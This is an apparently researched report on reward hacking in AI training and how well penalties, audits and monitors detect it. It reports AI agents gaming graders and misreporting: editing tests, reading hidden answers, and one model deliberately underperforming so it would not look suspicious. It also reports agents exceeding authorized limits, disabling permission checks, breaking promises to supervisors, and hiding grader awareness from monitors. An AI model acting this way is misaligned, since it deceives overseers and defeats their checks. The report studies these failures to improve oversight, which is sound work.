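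Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which leaves the reward for a flagged run unchanged. The check decides only which of the model's parameters, or weights, learn from that run. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to delete later.
2. Train the model with both sets active, giving flagged hacks their usual reward.
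3. If the check flags a run, update only the set that will be deleted. Otherwise, update both.
4. After training, delete the second set.

The purpose is to collect the hacking behavior in parameters that the developer can remove. Flagging a hack doesn't lower its reward, so the reward doesn't steer training toward hacks that the check misses.

Between these updates, Ward and colleagues also trained the model with the second set switched off, using programming problems without loopholes. They did this so that the model would still work after the deletion.

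During training on the arithmetic puzzles, the model used the visible hack in up to 38% of runs. After the researchers deleted the second set of parameters, it hacked in 1.6%, which was less than before reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a version of the task without loopholes rose from 60% to about 79%. When they repeated the procedure but ignored the check and updated both sets every time, the final model still hacked in about 22% of runs. So the improvement did not come simply from adding parameters and deleting half of them.

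The undetected hacks may have stayed rare because the visible one already earned the full reward, so the model had nothing to gain by switching. This can't be the only reason, since GRAFT also worked in some of the simpler tasks where undetected hacks appeared throughout training. The different kinds of hack may also rely on some of the same parameters, in which case deleting what the model learned from one kind would also weaken the others.

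GRAFT can fail if the different kinds of hacks have little in common. In one of the simpler tasks, swapping which hacks the check could detect left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. GRAFT can also fail when the model hacks in every run, because there are no honest runs to learn from. In such a case, a penalty taught the task slightly better than GRAFT did.

In the simpler tasks, Ward and colleagues also made the check randomly miss some of the visible hacks. GRAFT produced less hacking than a penalty at every detection rate they tried, from 100% down to 10%, but it often did worse on the task. It also lost its advantage over inoculation prompting, a simpler method, when only half of the arithmetic puzzles allowed hacking, and the two methods then worked equally well.

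The largest test used supervised fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the training examples contained hacks, and the researchers labeled only a fifth of those. When they told the model to hack, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples hacked in roughly 30% of tasks. Without that instruction, most methods produced little hacking and the comparison was unclear. The experiment used only one training run per method.

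### What moves the threshold

The rewards in the coding task from Wong and colleagues show how difficulty and the size of the penalty work together. If the penalty is w times the reward for a correct solution, the break-even accuracy becomes

a = 1/2 + (1 − s)/(2w)

| Honest solve rate | Penalty half the reward | Penalty equal to the reward | Penalty double the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 130% (impossible) | 90% | 70% |
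| 35% | 115% (impossible) | 82.5% | 66% |
| 49% | 101% (impossible) | 75.5% | 63% |

With the smallest penalty, hacking would earn more reward than honest work even if the check were perfect. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that small penalties did nothing to prevent hacking. Doubling the penalty lowers the required accuracy more than switching from hard to easier problems does, but it had a side effect that the formula leaves out and that easier problems did not have. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score for hacking, in 40% of runs the model learned to give only wrong answers.

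The table also assumes random errors, which do little harm to training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training on programming tasks with random errors in the reward. When the grader passed 5% of wrong solutions and rejected 5% of correct ones, the best average test score during training was 0.89. Raising both error rates to 30% lowered it only to 0.87. Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

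A grader's detection rate can be almost irrelevant when its errors follow a pattern. In one arithmetic experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. After about 50 steps, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and progress stopped. In another comparison, between two graders with similar patterns of error, the one that made fewer errors before training caused performance to collapse, while the other only limited the improvement. Developers therefore need to measure detection again during training, using a separate check that does not affect the reward.

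Exploration determines whether the model finds such a pattern. Off-policy training and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model both limit exploration, but they can prevent the model from finding better honest solutions. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever weaker versions of this penalty, so a strong one may not be practical for the most capable systems. They also expect larger models to learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. But in their tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters, lie detectors worked slightly better on larger models. Their training experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size.

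## What audits of real training runs and agents show

The experiments with partial oversight used fairly small models and loopholes that the researchers chose. Audits of working systems can cover the larger models, long realistic tasks, and accidental flaws that those experiments leave out. In an audit, people or other AI models search the records of runs for deviations.

An audit counts only the deviations that the auditors recognize, and they are most likely to miss the best-concealed ones. If they find ten, the runs they examined contained about 20 at a detection rate of 50%, or about 200 at a rate of 5%. Auditors can't determine the detection rate from the records alone.

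Published cases are also not a random sample, because researchers look where they expect to find something. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. Before building the benchmark, the researchers ran five agents on an existing project, autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. They found no clear cheating, even after adding pressure and unrealistic targets. In another existing project, an agent running on Claude cheated in none of four runs under the normal rules, but in four of five after the researchers removed the rules that forbade specific cheats. They then designed new tasks that each contained a shortcut, so the high cheating rates they found on those tasks shouldn't be read as rates for AI research in general.

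### Four confirmed hacks in 4,352 runs

One of the few audits of a real system to give a denominator comes from the Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*. The team trained Occamy-1.0, a model for office work such as updating customer records and editing files. It audited complete runs in three stages:

1. Programs searched for signs of tampering and for oddities such as a high reward after very little work.
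2. Reviewers judged each run in the context of its task, and every suspicious run got an independent second review.
3. The team compared the most serious judgments with the raw record of the agent's actions and the grader's evidence.

In the latest audit, the team confirmed four hacks in 4,352 runs (about 0.09%), all from repeated attempts at the same task. The team concluded that hacking at this model's scale came mainly from defects in tasks and grading systems, not from strategic deception.

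The concentration of hacks in one task supports that conclusion but makes the rate less informative. The four hacks are closer to one observation than to four, because the count depends on how often the sample happened to include that task. The team confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and it labeled cases with missing evidence "unknown". It also excluded ordinary errors, so the count covers fewer cases than "concealed deviation" would.

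The team had also found that some training tasks asked the agent to interpret images without giving it a working image service, and the grader rewarded plausible made-up answers. In other cases, agents found answers in grading files that were available while they worked, or in public copies of the source datasets. The team now adds the grading files only after the agent has stopped working.

The Accio Team also warns that filtering tasks by pass rate can promote hacks. Developers often look for tasks that a model solves occasionally, because these are hard but possible. Suppose a task requires a broken tool, and in one of 16 attempts the agent bypasses the tool and reads the underlying database. The task now looks hard but possible, although its only passing run is a hack, so training on it would reward only the hack. A low average rate of hacking therefore gives little reassurance about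 individual tasks, and in the Countdown-Code experiment a 1.2% share of hacks was enough for hacking to take over in some models. The team gives the database case as an example of the risk and does not measure its effect.

### Tasks with a planted shortcut

BAITBENCH avoids part of the detection problem because the researchers know where the shortcut is. In each task, an agent receives a table of training data and a public test set, and must write a program that scores as high as possible on the public test. A third dataset, hidden from the agent, lacks the shortcut. A program that does well on the public test but badly on the hidden data probably uses the shortcut.

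In the entity-overlap task, the rows come from entities such as users or devices, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β is a fixed set of weights, and b is an offset specific to the entity. An honest model can learn β. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can also look up each entity's average and recover b. This doesn't work on the hidden data, where all the entities are new.

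In the near-duplicate task, each public test row has four near copies in the training data with the same answer. In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%. An agent can score higher only by fitting its solution to the public labels.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents, with about 180 runs each. Two language models judged every run, and the table shows the share of runs they classified as reward hacking, averaged over the two.

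| Model | Entity overlap | Near-duplicates | No signal | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 31% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 23% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 70% | 9% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 66% | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55% | 0% | 8% | 21% |

Kimi's low hacking rate partly reflects a lack of effort, since more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It hacked in 47% of the runs that did record experiments.

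Looking up an entity's average is a normal technique, and a good one if future data will come from the same entities. Using it is arguably not hacking when the instructions ask only for a better score, as they did in half of the runs. In the other half, the instructions ruled out solutions that depended on entity overlap, duplicates or similar shortcuts, and the hacking rate was still 54%, compared with 60% in the first half. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, going from 62% to 38%.

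In 59% of the runs that both judges called hacks, the agent's notes identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. The stricter instructions made agents more likely to call the method invalid, but often didn't change what they submitted. The scores in these cases were misleading, but the agents acknowledged the problem in their notes. This fits better with concealment being a side effect of the shortcut than with the agents intending to conceal it.

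Difficulty also affected the hacking rate here. The rate fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 48% with 100,000, possibly because more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. The entity-overlap task did not follow this trend.

The most useful result for oversight is that the submitted code often did not directly show the hack. Of the 681 runs that both judges called hacks, 272 (40%) had no shortcut that either judge classified as directly visible in the code. In the no-signal task, all 41 runs that both judges called hacks were identified using evidence from the course of the run, and the steps the judges cited typically covered about half of the interaction. A reviewer who reads only the final code would have little chance of catching an agent that tried many models against the public score and kept the one that scored best by chance.

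The judges also had information that most auditors lack, because their instructions named the shortcut in each task and included the scores on the hidden data. They agreed with each other on 94% of runs, but each judge matched the human labels on only 19 of 25 cases, most of them difficult.

### Rates from developers and evaluators

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, sometimes state hacking rates. Anthropic tests its models on impossible tasks, where an apparent success must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

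| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less often in every case. On computer-use tasks, the instruction not to hack seems to have made Opus 4.6 hack more often. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest attempt usually has some chance of succeeding.

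Monitoring of everyday use gives much lower figures. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled. This behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and was aimed at finishing the user's task.

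If a completion is one response and a long task takes 200 responses, a rate of 0.01% of completions could mean that up to 2% of long tasks contain such a case. The rate also includes only cases that the monitoring caught. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

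An outside evaluation shows how much undetected hacks could distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

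| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. An outcome filter counts cheating as success, and doing so here multiplied the estimate by at least 24. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 11,400 hours.

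Individual incidents can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A run of Mythos Preview reveals more about aims, because concealment was something the model aimed for as well as an effect of what it did. Højmark and colleagues recount from its system card that the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

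### Four stages of one training run

A single model's hacking rate doesn't show whether selection raised or lowered it. Højmark and colleagues came closer to answering that question by comparing four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

Because different motives can produce the same behavior, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If R is the share of programs written in a given style, the gap between the copies is

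Δ = logit R(grader for, other against) − logit R(grader against, other for)

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers averaged this gap over three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 coding tests. The gap grew from the early to the late versions whether the other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents pitted two of these other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

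The team then repeated the procedure with honesty instead of style. In the main test, an agent promises a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the agent could falsify a regulatory report showed a similar pattern.

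Redwood Research trained two open models on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests without checking how it did so. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far these models followed the grader on one matter of style. The average shift in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before training and 15 after. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

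This is evidence that selection by score can strengthen a tendency to follow the grader, not that o3 deviated more often as its training went on. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so the quality of the grader still matters.

The o3 result also comes from a single training run, with no parallel run under a different reward for comparison. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. Given these limits and the failed attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3, it is unclear how widely the effect occurs.

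### How one developer filters now

Developers can also change the filter before it rewards a hack. Reflection AI's November 2026 account of training Beam shows how many checks a large training run may now involve.

Reflection AI did much of the work before training, when it narrowed several million tasks to nearly one million. For command-line tasks, a reference solution had to earn the full reward in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero every time. An adversarial agent with a list of known hacks then tried to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and the company dropped every task on which the agent succeeded. For software tasks, another agent wrote the requirements before reading the hidden tests, then looked for incomplete solutions that would pass the tests.

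The company also removed tasks that a strong model failed on every attempt, since some of these were probably impossible. It removed mathematics questions with guessable answers, such as yes-or-no questions and those with very common answers like 0 or 1. Removing tasks with weak tests makes shortcuts less likely to pass, and removing impossible tasks eliminates cases where only a shortcut can pass.

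During training, the company graded software submissions in a separate environment, so an agent could not pass by altering its own machine. The judge also reviewed passing solutions, and detected hacks received zero reward. Some of the company's own command-line tasks first used the same environment for the agent and the grader, but the company separated them after finding the shared setup too easy to hack.

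Reflection AI also reviewed groups of runs and removed tasks when it saw new hacks. This is sensible, but it filters out only the tasks whose hacks reviewers recognize. For example, if 30 of 1,000 tasks were open to hacking and reviewers would recognize the hacks on 25 of them, removing those 25 would bring the detected hacking rate to zero while leaving five exploitable tasks in place.

Tests by the security company Gray Swan suggest that these safeguards did not make Beam unwilling to exceed authorized limits. When the model could solve a simulated hacking exercise within those limits, it stayed within them in all five attempts. When it could finish only by exceeding them, it did so in four of five. In 6 of 44 attempts, it also adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. The samples are small, but the contrast in the hacking exercise is consistent with the results on impossible tasks.

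### Rare, or rarely detected

These findings could mean that hacks are rare and come mostly from broken tasks, or only that the kinds of hacks auditors can detect are rare.

The argument for blaming broken tasks is based on where the known hacks occurred. All four hacks in the Occamy audit came from one task, and Beam exceeded its authorized limits only when it had no permitted way to finish. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that current models misbehave more on impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed at them without cheating or lying.

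The very different rates in Occamy and BAITBENCH are compatible with this explanation. If agents hack 57% of the time when a shortcut is available, about seven of the 4,352 runs would need to have a shortcut to produce four hacks on average. The models and tasks differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that agents with a strong tendency to hack can have a very low overall rate if good opportunities are scarce.

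Occamy's true hack rate could be higher than the audit found. To match the 1.2% in the Countdown-Code examples, the sample would have to contain about 52 hacks, 48 of which the audit missed. The team reviewed every run, so it seems unlikely to have missed that much obvious tampering. Missing that many is more plausible if the hacks were like those in the no-signal task, where no single action looks wrong and the judges relied on hidden data.

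An auditor who reads only what a model writes can miss signs that it is aware of being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Being aware of a grader is not the same as hacking, so the 5% figure does not measure how often the model hacked.

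A falling hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret when it depends on auditors recognizing hacks. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer such problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was being tested. This may complicate the interpretation, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them just as often but mentioned them less.

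The drop in hacking from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on impossible tasks is better evidence of improvement, because any pass on those tasks is enough to show that the model hacked. But a model might also hack less because it recognizes the test.

Broken tasks best explain tampering, such as editing tests or reading hidden answers, which leaves actions an auditor can identify. They explain failures much less well when the quality of the work is hard to check. Redwood Research argues that AI systems may learn to do well only in ways that are easy to verify, and that AI safety research is especially vulnerable to this because mistakes there are hard to notice. A model can produce a careless analysis with a confident summary even when the task isn't broken and without taking any forbidden action, so an audit designed to find tampering would miss it.
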